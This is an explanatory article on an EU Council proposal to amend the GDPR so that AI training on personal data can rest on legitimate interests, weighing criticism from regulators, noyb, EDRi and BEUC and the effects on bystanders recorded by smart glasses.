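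The EU's data protection regulators consider the article unnecessary, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their opinion on the Commission's proposal. The regulators had already confirmed that legitimate interests can be a legal ground for training AI, so they see no need for the GDPR to repeat it. If legislators keep the article anyway, the regulators want them to clarify how companies must weigh the interests involved, handle objections and inform people.

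#### noyb's criticism

Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, and that AI companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's fundamental rights. The rule would also apply to people who have never been customers of an AI company, such as bystanders.

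The word "automatically" probably goes too far. According to KIberblick, the new article relies on the existing ground of legitimate interests, so an authority could still weigh Ines's interests against the company's and decide in her favour. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, makes the more careful claim that such a rule risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. That might be damaging enough in practice, because authorities have limited time and money and would be arguing against companies that could say the legislators were on their side.

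noyb is on firmer ground when it argues that the Council's safeguards add nothing. The ordinary right to object and the general duty to comply with the GDPR apply to AI training already, so referring to them in a new article gives nobody any extra protection.

It also doubts that European companies would benefit, because most have neither the data nor the capital to compete with American ones. In smart glasses, for example, Meta has about three quarters of the market and receives the pictures, whereas a European start-up gains little from permission to train on recordings it doesn't have.

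The 35 members of Parliament had asked in March for a comprehensive assessment of the risks before the EU changed the GDPR. According to noyb, the Commission used a fast-track procedure and did not assess the effects on fundamental rights.

#### BEUC's earlier letter and what Parliament may do

On 16 December 2025, BEUC published a letter on the omnibus headed "keep protections under GDPR and uphold the AI Act". The Council's text became public on 22 October 2026, the same day as the letter on smart glasses, in which BEUC asked the EU to protect people's control over their personal data. The new article would weaken that control, at least for bystanders.

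Parliament has not yet taken a position. It will probably do so in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Any part of the text can still change, and the governments already reversed their own position between June and October.

Parliament could restore the unconditional right to object, which would help people like Ines. People who never learn that they are in a picture would need another measure, such as excluding people who appear in others' recordings from the new article, or requiring companies to blur strangers' faces before training on a picture. Either measure would still let companies train on what their own users write, which was the main subject of the dispute before smart glasses became popular. Only 35 of Parliament's 720 members signed the March question, so they would need many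 more votes.
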